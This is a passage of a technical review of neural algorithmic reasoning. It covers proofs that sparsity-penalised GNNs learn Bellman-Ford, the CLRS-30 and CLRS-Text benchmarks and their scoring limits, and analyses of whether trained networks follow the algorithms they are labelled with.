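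How well a GNN matches a dynamic programme depends on the graph it receives. Xu and colleagues predicted that GNNs would fail at subset sum, the problem of deciding whether some of the given numbers add up to 0, on the grounds that it is NP-hard and dynamic programming can't solve it. The GNNs did fail, but dynamic programming can solve the cases tested, which used six numbers between −200 and 200, by tracking which of the 2,401 possible totals are reachable. Wittig and colleagues show how to represent a similar dynamic programme as a graph for the knapsack problem, which asks for the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. The graph has one node for each combination of items considered and weight so far, and the best selection is a shortest path through it. A GNN whose only nodes are the six original numbers has no node for a partial total, so it doesn't match the dynamic programme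 for subset sum. Giving it the larger graph would do part of the computation in advance, just as sorting the treasures did for the MLP.

### Low loss that forces the Bellman-Ford rule

Nerem, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths*, proved a much stronger result for a single algorithm. They use a GNN that combines messages by taking their minimum, and begin with a version that has five parameters and one round:

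h(v) = ReLU( c · min over u of ReLU( p·d(u) + q·w(u,v) + b ) + b′ ).

Here u ranges over v's neighbours and v itself, which is at distance 0 from itself. If c is positive and b is not negative, this is exactly one step of Bellman-Ford whenever cp = cq = 1 and cb + b′ = 0.

Eight tiny graphs are enough to determine these values. Four of them have a single edge, of length 2, 4, 6 or 8, and the correct output at the far end is that length. The output would not depend on the edge length if the inner ReLU were off, or if the minimum came from the far node's own starting value, a large number that stands for infinity. Each of these two situations can therefore produce the correct output for at most one of the four graphs. On the remaining graphs, of which there are at least two, the output is a straight-line function of the length, with slope cq and intercept cb + b′. Two points determine a line,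 so cq must be 1 and cb + b′ must be 0. The other four graphs, with two edges each, fix cp in the same way.

A realistic GNN has far more parameters, and many settings of them could fit a small training set. Nerem and colleagues therefore add a sparsity penalty, making the loss the average absolute error plus η times the number of non-zero parameters. To teach K steps of Bellman-Ford, they use on the order of K² small graphs. Most are paths with K + 1 edges, where at most two edges have non-zero length.

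Let the network have L rounds, with L at least K, and let its internal MLPs have m layers. Let M be the number of nodes in the training set that the source can reach. Write S for mL + mK + K. The theorem applies when ε < η < 1/(2MS). If the loss is within ε of its lowest possible value, then on every graph the network's outputs match the K-step distances to within a factor of 1 ± 2Mε. (The published statement has Mε, but the proof arrives at 2Mε.)

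The proof first builds Bellman-Ford by hand with S non-zero parameters and no error, which gives a loss of ηS. It then shows that a network with fewer can't compete. One training graph has two rows of nodes, where moving along a row costs 0 and crossing to the other row costs 1. The source is at the start of one row, so the two nodes at the far end have distances 0 and 1. Unless at least K rounds use both the neighbours' values and the edge lengths, the network gives these two nodes the same output. That adds at least 1/M to the loss, more than the entire penalty of ηS. A similar argument shows that no round's update can be constant. So any network with a low enough loss has exactly S non-zero parameters, and these are so few that each node keeps only one number, which changes by the rule

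hₖ(v) = μₖ · min over u of ( hₖ₋₁(u) + νₖ·w(u,v) ).

Finally, the path graphs force the product of all the μ's to be close to 1. For each k, they also force the product of νₖ and the μ's from round k onwards to be close to 1.

This leaves some freedom in how the network scales its numbers. In the graph used earlier, the edges have length 2 between s and a, 5 between s and b, and 1 between a and b. If μ₁ = 7, ν₁ = 1, μ₂ = 1/7 and ν₂ = 7, then after one round a holds 14 and b holds 35, seven times the Bellman-Ford values. In the second round b takes the smallest of 35, 14 + 7 and 0 + 35, which is 21, and divides it by 7 to get 3. As in Bellman-Ford, b gets this value from the number at a. The theorem therefore proves that the network carries out the algorithm's steps, up to a constant factor in each round, as well as producing its outputs.

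The guarantee covers graphs with any number of nodes and any pattern of edges, provided that edge lengths are not negative and their total is smaller than the number used to represent infinity. However, it covers only K steps, so a node whose shortest path has more than K edges will get its best K-step distance, which may be wrong. Running the network again on its own output extends the search by another K steps, but the errors can compound. With K = L = m = 2, for example, S is 10 and the theorem allows relative errors of almost 10%, which could grow to about 33% after three passes.

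Measured errors were much smaller. Gradient descent cannot minimise a count of non-zero parameters, so Nerem and colleagues replaced the count with an L₁ penalty, the sum of the parameters' absolute values. They also added a few path graphs to make training easier. On random graphs of 1,000 nodes, a two-round network trained this way had an average relative error of 0.0035 after one pass and 0.0041 after three. Without the penalty, the errors were 0.0183 and 0.0951. The difference was larger for a one-round network. Both versions reached a training error of 0.002, but on a test set of cycles, complete graphs and random graphs the error was 0.00008 with the penalty and 0.212 without it, so fitting the curated examples was evidently not enough to learn the rule.

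Nerem and colleagues also tracked the parameters during training and found that, with the penalty, the two-round network approached a sparse form of Bellman-Ford. This form multiplies distances by some constant in the first round and divides by it in the second, as in the example with 7. A later study by He and colleagues found a subnetwork in models of this kind. Because the lowest possible loss is ηS, anyone can check whether the theorem applies to a trained network by calculating its loss, without needing a proof that gradient descent converges. Nerem and colleagues report that their penalised networks met the condition.

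### Guarantees that cover only outputs

Wittig and colleagues reduced the training set for Bellman-Ford to K + 1 paths and proved a similar guarantee for a weighted L₁ penalty, which gradient descent can minimise directly. These results require a network that has exactly K rounds and combines messages as single numbers, and both the penalty's strength and the edge lengths in the training set grow exponentially with K. On graphs of 1,024 nodes, their penalty gave an error of 0.0033, compared with 0.0056 for an ordinary L₁ penalty. An L₂ penalty, which shrinks large parameters but seldom makes them zero, gave an average error of 0.0369, with large variation between training runs.

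They also proved a theorem that covers many more algorithms, but its conclusion is weaker. The theorem assumes that the outputs of the algorithm and the network change no faster than some known rate as the input changes, and that every possible input is close to one of finitely many training inputs. A network that is nearly right on the training inputs must then be nearly right everywhere. For GNNs that take a minimum, a maximum or a mean, Wittig and colleagues define a distance between graphs under which a finite training set comes close to graphs of every size. The theorem then applies to a fixed number of steps of Bellman-Ford or PageRank (an algorithm that scores web pages by the links between them), and to knapsack problems with a limited number of items. It doesn't apply if messages are added up without normalisation, because a node's number of neighbours can grow without limit and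 no finite training set comes close to every case, though such networks might still learn.

This argument is only about outputs, so it applies to a network that uses any procedure whose output changes slowly enough. Nerem and colleagues can draw a conclusion about the steps the network takes because their penalty leaves no parameters for another procedure.

Ordinary NAR training departs from these assumptions. It usually has no sparsity penalty, its GNNs often have features that the theorems leave out, and its training sets consist mostly of random graphs. Nerem and colleagues allow additional training graphs, but these weaken the guarantee because M includes their nodes. Adding 10,000 random graphs of 20 connected nodes each would raise M above 200,000, and with S = 10 the loss would have to be within 0.00000025 of its minimum. Surplus parameters must also be exactly zero, because even one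 that isn't adds η to the loss, which is more than the permitted ε. None of these theorems shows that gradient descent will reach a low enough loss. Wittig and colleagues name this as an open problem.

### Learning a circuit first and compiling it

Another way to be sure of what a network computes is to learn the procedure before building the network. *Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization* (Ghoukasian and Kratsios, 2026) does this for functions that take B bits and return one bit. Its method, MACCHIATO, receives T random rows of the function's truth table, which lists the output for each input, and must predict the rest.

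The method first estimates the influence of each input bit, the probability that flipping the bit changes the output. In x AND y, flipping x matters only when y is 1, so x has an influence of 1/2, while an irrelevant bit has an influence of 0. The method keeps the few most influential bits and builds a small truth table over them, settling conflicts between rows by majority vote. A standard program called Espresso then finds a compact formula for this table, made of ANDs joined by ORs. Using the rows that the formula gets wrong, the method selects influential bits again and finds a second formula that predicts these errors. Combining the two formulas with XOR flips the first one's answer wherever the second predicts an error. After up to m such stages, the method replaces each gate in the circuit with a small ReLU network, using the gate-by-gate construction from Kratsios's earlier work.

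Ghoukasian and Kratsios prove that, with probability close to 1, the fraction of the truth table that the circuit gets wrong is at most

C · √( m · (2^S + S·log(eB/S) + log(m/δ)) / T ),

where S is now the largest number of bits that matter at any stage, C is an unspecified constant and δ is the permitted probability of failure, apart from failures in estimating the influences. The exponential term involves S and not B, so a function of 100 bits may be learnable if only five matter at each stage. The conditions are demanding, though. The errors left at each stage must depend on only a few bits, and those bits must stand out clearly from the rest in influence. The proof also uses a fresh batch of rows at each stage, whereas the practical method reuses the same rows.

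Estimating influence is also difficult because it requires pairs of rows that differ in a single bit. The theorem about influence assumes that such pairs are available, but random rows may contain hardly any. A sample of 10,000 random 20-bit rows contains, on average, about 48 pairs for each bit. With 30 bits the average falls to about 0.05, so most bits have no pair. The method then sets their influence to 0 and may stop before it has learned anything. In experiments on random functions that depend on only a few bits, the compiled networks beat gradient-trained MLPs of the same depth and width in several settings, including some with little data, but lost in others.

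The compiled network computes exactly the circuit that MACCHIATO inferred, but even a perfect score on the truth table would not show that this circuit produced the labels. The result also does not explain what ordinary gradient descent learns, because the procedure does not use gradient descent. Ghoukasian and Kratsios suggest using the compiled network as a starting point for further training, but note that the network may no longer match the circuit afterward.

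### Architecture and trained weights

Zhang, von Seeger and colleagues (2026), in *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks*, raise a general objection to inferring a network's algorithm from its architecture. If the architecture mirrors an algorithm, that interpretation fits every setting of the weights, including random ones. They call this generic algorithmic interpretability. A specific interpretation would depend on the actual weights, so different weights could be interpreted as different algorithms. When an architecture matches an algorithm but the trained weights have no clear relation to it, they call this an "algorithmic alignment gap". Xu and colleagues' definition of alignment is open to this objection because it refers only to modules that could learn the right functions.

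Zhang and colleagues initialize a network that classifies images of textures with weights that carry out a known procedure, the scattering transform, which uses fixed filters to measure detail at different scales and orientations. They then train the network while limiting how far the weights can move from their initial values. Under a stability condition, they prove an upper bound on the gap between training and test error that grows in proportion to the permitted distance. They say that the trained network "roughly retains" its original interpretation.

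However, the distance between two networks' weights is an unreliable guide to whether they carry out the same procedure. Changing every weight from 1 to 0.95 broke the tree of AND gates in the previous section, but moved its thirty weights a Euclidean distance of only 0.27. Conversely, rescaling a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights can move them a long way without changing the procedure.

Nerem and colleagues answer the objection better, at least for Bellman-Ford. Their theorem constrains the trained weights, up to rescaling that doesn't affect the computation. It also distinguishes between networks with the same architecture. Networks trained with and without the sparsity penalty both match Bellman-Ford part by part, so the generic interpretation fits them equally well, but the proof that a network follows the algorithm's steps applies only to those whose penalised loss is low enough.

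## Benchmark scores: CLRS-30 and CLRS-Text

Researchers have no theorems about the trained weights of most NAR networks, so they rely on test scores. Before 2022, each group generated its own test data, which made results hard to compare. *The CLRS Algorithmic Reasoning Benchmark* (Veličković, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, 2022) introduced a common set of tasks called CLRS-30. Its algorithms come from the textbook *Introduction to Algorithms* by Cormen, Leiserson, Rivest and Stein, whose initials give the benchmark its name.

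### Thirty algorithms from a textbook

Veličković and colleagues started with 94 algorithms and data structures from the textbook and kept 30. They dropped NP-hard problems because the benchmark needed correct answers for large inputs, and no known method computes those efficiently. They dropped tasks with numerical answers because the score would depend on how a network represents numbers. This excluded linear programming and maximum flow but not shortest paths, because a network can output each node's predecessor on the path without outputting the path's length. They also left out standalone data structures and algorithms that allocate new memory as they run, such as merge sort.

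Twelve of the remaining algorithms work on graphs, so this group counts most toward the average score. Four algorithms sort lists. Searching, dynamic programming and geometry have three each, greedy algorithms and string matching have two each, and the last algorithm finds the stretch of a list with the largest sum.

Every task takes the form of a graph. A list of numbers becomes one node per number, and a string becomes one node per character. Each piece of data is an input, an output or a hint, and belongs to a node, an edge or the whole graph. It can be a number, a category, a yes-or-no mark, a mark that exactly one node carries, or a pointer from one node to another. Each node also has a position between 0 and 1 that breaks ties, so an algorithm that could visit any of several nodes next takes the one with the smallest position.

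For insertion sort, the nodes stay where they are and only the pointers change. Each element points to its predecessor in the current list, and the element at the front points to itself. One mark shows which element the algorithm is inserting, and another, the slot, shows which element will come directly after it. These are the complete hints for the list 5, 2, 4, 3, 1:

| Inserting | Slot | 5 points to | 2 points to | 4 points to | 3 points to | 1 points to | List so far |
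|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start (5) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5, 2, 4, 3, 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2, 5, 4, 3, 1 |
| 4 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 2, 4, 5, 3, 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 2, 3, 4, 5, 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |

The pointers in the last row are also the output. The textbook's insertion sort moves each element left one place at a time until it fits, but the hints skip these moves because a GNN can compare an element with all the others at once. A network that reproduced every hint would therefore be following a shortened version of the algorithm. Veličković and colleagues shortened the other algorithms in the same way, trying to make each hint predictable from the previous one in a single round of message passing.

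The original training set has 1,000 runs of each algorithm on inputs with 16 nodes, and the test set has 32 runs on inputs with 64. Tasks with one answer for the whole graph get 64 times as many test runs. The inputs are random, with numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and, for most graph tasks, a fixed probability for each edge. The score is a micro-averaged F1, which for pointers is the share that are correct across all test inputs. Hints do not count towards it. In the 2022 experiments, the length of the algorithm's own run set the number of steps the network took, so the networks did not have to determine when to stop.

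### From 52% to 83%

The 2022 baselines scored well on inputs of the training size but poorly on larger ones. A message-passing network that combined messages by taking their maximum averaged 96.6% on 16 nodes and 51.0% on 64. Its score fell from 100% to 6.5% on depth-first search, which follows one path as far as it can before backtracking, and from 100% to 3.9% on simple string matching. A pointer graph network, which sends messages only along edges that the inputs or hints mark as relevant, had the best average at 64 nodes, 52.3%.

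In *A Generalist Neural Algorithmic Learner*, Ibarz, Kurin and colleagues (2022) raised the average to 80.0%, mostly by changing the training. Earlier networks received the true hints half the time during training but had to continue from their own predictions in testing. Ibarz and colleagues made training stable enough to use the network's own predictions throughout. They also generated new examples continuously, in sizes up to 16, and varied the density of the graphs.

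Among other changes, Ibarz and colleagues replaced the evenly spaced positions with random ones in the same order. With even spacing, a string-matching network could rely on the pattern and text having the same lengths as in training, but both were four times as long at test time. The group's processor, Triplet-GMPNN, also computes messages over groups of three nodes. A single processor trained on all thirty tasks matched, on average, the networks trained separately on each task.

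In these designs, the processor receives the predicted hints and its own vectors from the previous step. Bohde, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Markov Property of Neural Algorithmic Reasoning*, argue that the vectors are unnecessary because the hints contain the algorithm's whole state. In the table above, each row and the list's values are enough to work out the next row. Their ForgetNet removes the vectors, so only the predicted hints change from one step's input to the next. It scored higher than the same network with the vectors on 23 of the 30 tasks, with gains of 66.8 percentage points on depth-first search and 24.6 on insertion sort. This suggests that the earlier network relied on information in the vectors that helped its performance on 16 nodes but hurt it on 64.

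ForgetNet did worse on Floyd-Warshall, the algorithm that finds the shortest distance between every pair of nodes by trying each node as a stopover. Early in training its predicted hints are often wrong, and without the vectors each step has only those hints to work from. A second version, G-ForgetNet, adds a gate that can let the vectors through and a penalty that pushes the gate towards closing. G-ForgetNet averaged 82.9%.

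Small differences between such averages mean little. *Richer Representations for Neural Algorithmic Reasoning via Auxiliary Reconstruction* reports that also training the encoder to reconstruct the current state raises Triplet-GMPNN's average from 83.6% to 87.1%. But other comparisons put Triplet-GMPNN at 80.0%, so two measurements of the same network differ by as much as the improvement. The paper's best figure, 88.4%, takes the best result from several settings. *Latent Space Representations of Neural Algorithmic Reasoners* (2023) repeated the Triplet-GMPNN experiments and got 68%, rather than the usual 91%, for finding articulation points (nodes whose removal splits a graph), with a standard deviation of 34 points over five runs.

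### Training without hints

In 2022, Veličković and colleagues called hints fundamental to progress. In *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Without Intermediate Supervision*, Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2023) trained networks without hints, using only inputs and final outputs. They added an objective that constrains the network's internal computation without using the algorithm's steps. Their networks were competitive with those trained on hints and much better at sorting.

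FloydNet (Yu, Zeng and Ye, 2026) stores a vector for every ordered pair of nodes instead of one for every node. To update the pair (i, k), it combines the vectors for (i, j) and (j, k) across every possible stopover node j. This resembles Floyd-Warshall, but FloydNet processes all stopovers at once and learns how to combine and weight them, so its design does not force it to execute that algorithm. The computation per layer grows with the cube of the number of nodes.

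FloydNet averages 96.6%, although for ten tasks the score comes from a network trained with hints. Hints raised its score on depth-first search from 75% to 100% but lowered it on binary search from 94% to 25%. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of hints, because predicting them took so much memory that the networks trained with hints had eight layers, while the others had 32 to 80. With a fixed training set rather than unlimited fresh examples, the average was only 90.1%, and the score on Knuth-Morris-Pratt string matching was 27% rather than 99%.

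The following scores, all percentages on 64-node inputs, show where models improved. The pointer graph network had the highest average score of the 2022 baselines.

| Algorithm | Pointer graph network (2022) | Triplet-GMPNN (2022) | G-ForgetNet (2024) | FloydNet (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | 99.6 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Bellman-Ford | 93.0 | 97.4 | 99.2 | 100.0 |
| Depth-first search | 8.7 | 100.0 | 74.3 | 100.0 |
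| Insertion sort | 44.4 | 87.2 | 98.4 | 100.0 |
| Heapsort | 5.3 | 49.1 | 57.5 | 100.0 |
| Knuth-Morris-Pratt | 2.0 | 19.5 | 12.5 | 99.4 |
| Floyd-Warshall | 28.8 | 48.5 | 56.3 | 96.2 |
| Strongly connected components | 20.8 | 43.4 | 53.5 | 90.1 |
| Maximum subarray | 65.2 | 76.4 | 79.0 | 86.2 |
| Optimal binary search tree | 71.0 | 73.8 | 83.6 | 82.9 |
| Quickselect | 3.7 | 0.5 | 6.3 | 80.3 |
| Average of all 30 | 52.3 | 80.0 | 82.9 | 96.6 |

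The insertion sort and heapsort tasks differ only in their hints. Triplet-GMPNN, trained with hints, scored 87% on insertion sort and 49% on heapsort, so the choice of algorithm evidently affected what it learned. FloydNet was trained without hints, so the two tasks were identical for it. Its 100% on heapsort shows that it can sort, but nothing in its training favoured heapsort over any other sorting method.

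*Attention at Absolute Zero* (Mohsenvand, November 2026) has the highest averages so far, 97.0% with a separate network for each task and 97.2% with one network for all thirty. It also stores a vector for every pair of nodes and trains without hints. Half of the network uses learned tests to decide which stopovers count for each pair, and passes only comparisons between the counts to the next step. The other half passes the best stopover's strength as a real number. Each single-task network has fewer than 0.2 million parameters, compared with 73 million for a 32-layer FloydNet.

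Mohsenvand also reports 98.0% for a combination that uses a different type of network, the cold block, on some tasks. The cold block passes only yes-or-no bits from step to step and keeps the input's numbers separate, so they affect the bits only through comparisons. Mohsenvand made some of the choices behind the 98.0% after seeing results, and the choices registered in advance give 94.8%. Earlier versions of the design had also been scored on the official test set, and those scores may have influenced the final version.

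Several tasks remain difficult. On strongly connected components, which are groups of nodes that can all reach one another, the task is to label each group by a particular member. Most wrong answers identified the right group but the wrong member, choosing among the nodes where edges enter from other groups. Training graphs with at most 16 nodes rarely have groups with several such nodes. Adding graphs that do have them raised the cold block's score from 90.0% to 98.2%. The network had apparently learned a rule that worked for nearly all small graphs, and no test on similar graphs would have exposed it. For optimal binary search trees, Mohsenvand found that training did not discover the necessary recurrence, although a search through short programs did. (The programs came from a small set that Mohsenvand had designed knowing the answer.)

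### Accuracy per node and correct answers

An average accuracy of 97% over nodes is compatible with very different shares of fully correct graphs. With 64 nodes, it means about two wrong pointers per graph. If errors were independent, all 64 pointers would be right with probability 0.97^64, so only about 14% of graphs would be entirely correct. If all the errors fell on a few graphs, up to 97% would be. One wrong pointer near the source of a shortest-path tree also makes the route to every node beyond it wrong.

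Yu and colleagues had this problem when they tested FloydNet on the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. Across several versions of the model, the F1 score for individual edges stayed above 90% while the share of tours that were optimal ranged from 0% to 96%, so they switched to counting optimal tours. *Tackling GNARLy Problems* (2025) also scores the CLRS graph tasks by whether the whole solution is correct.

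### Depth and shape of the test graphs

For some algorithms, a test on 64 nodes is also easier than the graph size suggests. In Mohsenvand's analysis, the shortest paths in the official Bellman-Ford test had at most seven edges, because random graphs of this kind have short routes between most nodes. A network that failed on paths of more than ten edges could therefore still get a perfect score. Training graphs with 16 nodes can have paths of up to 15 edges, so the larger test graphs don't require the network to handle longer paths.

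Mohsenvand then tested trained Bellman-Ford networks on a map of 250 towns where the farthest town was 63 roads from the source. After 71 rounds, three networks of the type that averages 97.0% on the benchmark found the right predecessor for 58, 27 and 137 of the 250 towns. They made no mistakes within 26 roads of the source, which is well beyond the training depth. Three cold blocks got all 250 right, but their programming already included the rule for adding and comparing route lengths, so they had less to learn.

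The shape of the graphs can affect scores even when their size stays at 64 nodes. On long, chain-like graphs, a version trained on eleven tasks scored 50.9% on Bellman-Ford. About 49% of the nodes in these graphs are unreachable from the source and should point to themselves, so a network that made every node point to itself would have scored almost as well.

Depth-first search is harder to extend to larger graphs because each step depends on the last. FloydNet, trained without hints on 16-node graphs, scored only 61% on depth-first search with 160 nodes, but 99% on Dijkstra's algorithm. Cold blocks found every predecessor in depth-first search on graphs of up to 128 nodes. *Tackling GNARLy Problems* notes that networks restricted to discrete states have also solved several CLRS tasks perfectly.

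Another of Mohsenvand's tests gives more direct evidence of how a network works. It changes the input's numbers but keeps every relevant comparison, and therefore the right answer, the same. For shortest paths, adding a constant to all routes between the same two nodes does not change which is shortest, so an exact execution of Bellman-Ford would return the same predecessors. The cold blocks never changed an answer, but the networks that take in the numbers directly changed up to 636 of 2,048 on Bellman-Ford. This shows that those networks had not learned a rule that depends only on the comparisons, but not that they used another method on ordinary inputs, because the altered numbers may have been unlike any in training.

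### One reference run

CLRS-30 accepts only one answer per input, even when several are valid. For example, a depth-first search that visited neighbours in a different order would produce another correct tree, but the benchmark would mark many of its pointers wrong because they don't follow its tie-breaking rule. A model can therefore score low even when its solutions are valid. *Tackling GNARLy Problems* partly avoids this problem in training by treating next steps as equally good if the algorithm could have taken them under another numbering of the nodes.

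High scores have the opposite weakness, since any procedure that ends with the right pointers scores 100%. *Structured Progressive Knowledge Activation for LLM-Driven Neural Architecture Search* (2026) nevertheless treats success on CLRS as evidence of "reasoning in a manner consistent with the underlying computation graph" of the algorithm. FloydNet scores 100% on insertion sort, bubble sort, heapsort and quicksort, but its networks for the four have the same design and the same training task, and only the label differs. Its scores are therefore not evidence that each network follows the algorithm it is labeled with. The score also doesn't measure intermediate states, so it can't show whether networks trained with hints follow the named algorithms more closely.

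### CLRS-Text

*The CLRS-Text Algorithmic Reasoning Language Benchmark* (Markeeva et al., 2024) converts the thirty tasks into text for language models. It defines reasoning as "a robust procedure for solving instances of a problem", where robust means that the model behaves consistently across varied instances. The procedure doesn't have to be perfectly accurate, and the model doesn't have to write it down. Kratsios and colleagues' definition requires a network to emulate each gate of a chosen circuit, whereas this one counts insertion sort and heapsort equally as reasoning about sorting. That makes reasoning in the CLRS-Text sense easier to test from a model's outputs, though only at the input sizes tried.

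In the text version of insertion sort, the model receives the list [5 2 4 3 1] and must write the later lists from the last column of the insertion-sort table, ending with [1 2 3 4 5]. To fit the traces into small models' limited input length, Markeeva and colleagues print only the variable that becomes the output. This leaves out the marks for the inserted element and the slot, so the text contains less of the algorithm's state than the graph hints do. If a step doesn't change the list, the trace repeats it.

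Only the final list counts toward the score, and it must match the correct one exactly. A model could write a faulty trace followed by the right answer and get full marks. But the test uses new random instances each time, so a model can't succeed by remembering published answers.

Markeeva and colleagues trained Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google, on all thirty tasks at selected sizes. They tested it on those sizes, on sizes in between and on larger ones, up to 64 where the text fitted. A variant with randomised position codes, intended to help with longer inputs, generalised better, but its accuracy still dropped quickly beyond the largest training size. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a general-purpose model given two worked examples per question and no special training, did worse than the fine-tuned Gemma. Both models are now old, so these results don't show what language models can do in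 late 2026. The text format is still used, for instance in *ORION* (2026), which trains transformers on eight of the tasks at size 16 and tests them at 64.

Markeeva and colleagues report that the language models "barely extrapolate at all", while GNNs easily handle inputs four times larger. They suspect the difference arises because language models write an answer one token at a time, whereas a GNN can predict many parts of it at once. However, some of the difference comes from the scoring. The GNN scores are averages over nodes, while a language model's answer counted only if all of it was correct. Under that stricter rule, a GNN with 97% of its pointers correct might solve only 14% of the problems.

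### Language models with a separate processor

One response to these results is to connect a language model to a GNN that has already learned the algorithms. Bounsi and colleagues did this in 2024 with TransNAR, in which a transformer reads the problem as text and a pre-trained GNN receives it as a graph. The transformer's layers attend to the GNN's node vectors. This hybrid did better on CLRS-Text than the transformer alone, including on problem sizes outside the training range, but it needs a graph version of every problem. Its score measures the whole system, so a correct answer could depend mainly on the GNN, mainly on the transformer, or on both.

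Mohsenvand divides the work more clearly in experiments with language models. Each problem lists statements such as "Maria Lopez is the mother of Tom Baker", and the task is to determine whether one person is another's ancestor. Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model from 2024, reads each statement separately to identify the parent, and a cold block combines the results. After training on problems with at most 16 statements, the block answered every test question correctly with up to 1,000 statements, in six training runs. The language model alone did no better than chance on problems with 64 or more statements. But it had to answer yes or no immediately, so the comparison doesn't show how well it would do if it wrote out the steps.

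These blocks compute with a finite table of bits, so Mohsenvand could check the trained weights directly. The check proved that all 23 blocks that had learned the task give the right answer for any number of statements, if the language model reads the sentences correctly and nobody is their own ancestor.

The check also rejected a block that would have passed an ordinary test. This block solved all 3,000 random problems when given as many rounds as it needed, but it took 2k rounds to follow a chain of k statements. With the permitted number of rounds, it failed on chains of only four statements. The proven blocks join shorter chains into longer ones, so the number of rounds they need grows only with the logarithm of the chain's length.

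### Models that write and run code

A language model with a Python interpreter can run code instead of executing the algorithm itself. Yu and colleagues note that McLeish and colleagues tested ChatGPT on CLRS tasks in 2024 and reported that it solved problems using Python. Markeeva and colleagues turned off code tools in their own tests because implementations of these textbook algorithms are common on GitHub, and frontier models have very likely trained on them.

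When a model can use a Python interpreter, a good score shows that it can recognise the problem, write a suitable program and pass the right data to it. Python carries out the additions and comparisons, so the score doesn't show whether the model can execute the algorithm itself.

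## Intermediate states of accurate networks

CLRS-30 doesn't score hints, but researchers can still compare them with what a network computes before its final answer. In one recent comparison, a standard neural network for sorting had computed most of its answers long before insertion sort would have.

### A sorting network that finishes early

In *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort*, Konstantinos Mylonas and Thrasyvoulos Spyropoulos trained the official CLRS baseline on insertion sort and recorded two parts of its training loss. The output loss measures errors in the final pointers, and the hint loss measures errors in the predicted intermediate states. Over 1,000 training steps, the output loss fell quickly, while the hint loss fluctuated and barely fell. One representative hint had low accuracy at all 15 insertions needed to sort a list of 16 numbers.

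Mylonas and Spyropoulos then applied the output decoder, the part of the network that turns node vectors into final pointers, after every step, though it normally runs only after the last. They did this for 64 lists of 16 numbers and counted the lists that came out fully sorted. There were 5 after step 2, 13 after step 3, 32 after step 4 and 52 after step 10. Insertion sort itself finished 5 lists at step 14 and the other 59 at step 15. This is about what one would expect, because the algorithm inserts one number per step and finishes a step early only if the last number is the largest, which happens for one list in 16, or about 4 in 64.

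After step 4, insertion sort has put only the first five numbers in order, so a network that held nothing beyond that state would be far from an answer. But the network can use a much faster method. Its processor connects every pair of numbers, and its messages can depend on both sender and receiver, so it can compare each number with all the others in one round and find the largest one below it. In the list 5, 2, 4, 3, 1, the 5 would point to 4, the 4 to 3 and so on, which is the required output.

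Mylonas and Spyropoulos don't claim to know which method the network uses. They note that an early decode doesn't identify a procedure, that the network doesn't stop early, and that the decoder normally never receives these intermediate vectors. They call the behaviour "rush-to-output" and count it as evidence against the claim that the network's states closely track insertion sort. That conclusion seems right, although some of the sorting may happen in the decoder, which compares pairs of nodes to choose each pointer. The processor must contribute too, because the number of sorted lists rises from 5 to 52 while the decoder stays the same.

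A more serious doubt is whether the baseline was trained for long enough. The plotted losses cover 1,000 steps, but *Mind The Gap* (Saldyt and Kambhampati, 2025) gives 10,000 as the default for networks of this kind. Mylonas and Spyropoulos do not report how long they trained the baseline in total or its test accuracy, so its hint predictions might have improved after the plotted steps, and it is unclear how well it sorted.

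The gap between Triplet-GMPNN's scores on insertion sort and heapsort suggests that hints can affect a network that doesn't follow them. Some of that gap may come from the different lengths of the two reference runs.

### A shortest-path network that needs its steps

*Latent Space Representations of Neural Algorithmic Reasoners* (2023), an older study of Bellman-Ford, found a closer match. Mirjanić, Pascanu and Veličković simplified a pointer graph network until its only non-linear operation was taking a maximum, which is still enough to represent Bellman-Ford. They recorded its 128-number node vectors at every step, took the maximum over the nodes, and looked for the directions in which the results varied most. Three directions accounted for 96.4% of the variation, compared with the 2.3% expected if it had been spread evenly across all 128.

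Mirjanić and colleagues also changed edge lengths without changing the algorithm's choices. They assigned each node v a number p(v) and replaced the length w(u,v) of the edge from u to v with w(u,v) + p(u) − p(v). In the earlier graph with nodes s, a and b, setting p(a) = 1 and the other two to 0 shortens the edge from s to a from 2 to 1 and lengthens the edge from a to b from 1 to 2. The route from s to b through a still has length 3, the direct edge still has length 5, and the algorithm picks the same predecessor for every node at every step. When they generated many such variants of several random graphs, the vectors formed a separate cluster for each original graph.

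Graphs in the same cluster have the same edges and similar lengths, which could be enough to produce the clusters even if the network doesn't group graphs by how the algorithm runs on them. A better comparison would include changes of the same size that do alter the algorithm's choices.

Stopping this network early greatly reduced its accuracy, whereas the sorting network often had its answer by step 4. Mirjanić and colleagues infer that the network processes each new node at the same step as Bellman-Ford. However, the connections within each network explain part of the difference. A pointer graph network sends messages mainly along the edges of the input graph, so information about a distant source can't reach a node much sooner, whatever method the network uses. The sorting network connects every pair of numbers directly.

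The network's mistakes give further evidence about its procedure. Its final predictions were much closer to those of true Bellman-Ford than to those of a greedy version that compares single edges instead of whole routes. When it predicted the wrong predecessor, it had nearly always predicted the right one at an earlier step and then overwritten it, usually because two routes had similar lengths. Running the network for too many steps also lowered its accuracy, whereas extra steps don't change Bellman-Ford's result. On sparser graphs, where distances are longer, accuracy dropped from 93% to 87%, and scaling down the edge lengths restored it. These mistakes are consistent with a network that roughly follows Bellman-Ford but represents distances imprecisely, and only within the range it saw in training.

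### Writing an algorithm into a graph attention network

Saldyt and Kambhampati compared learned networks with exact solutions in the same kind of network. They used neural compilation to write Bellman-Ford and breadth-first search into graph attention networks, which are GNNs in which each node takes a weighted average of its neighbours' vectors. The network scores each neighbour, and a function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1.

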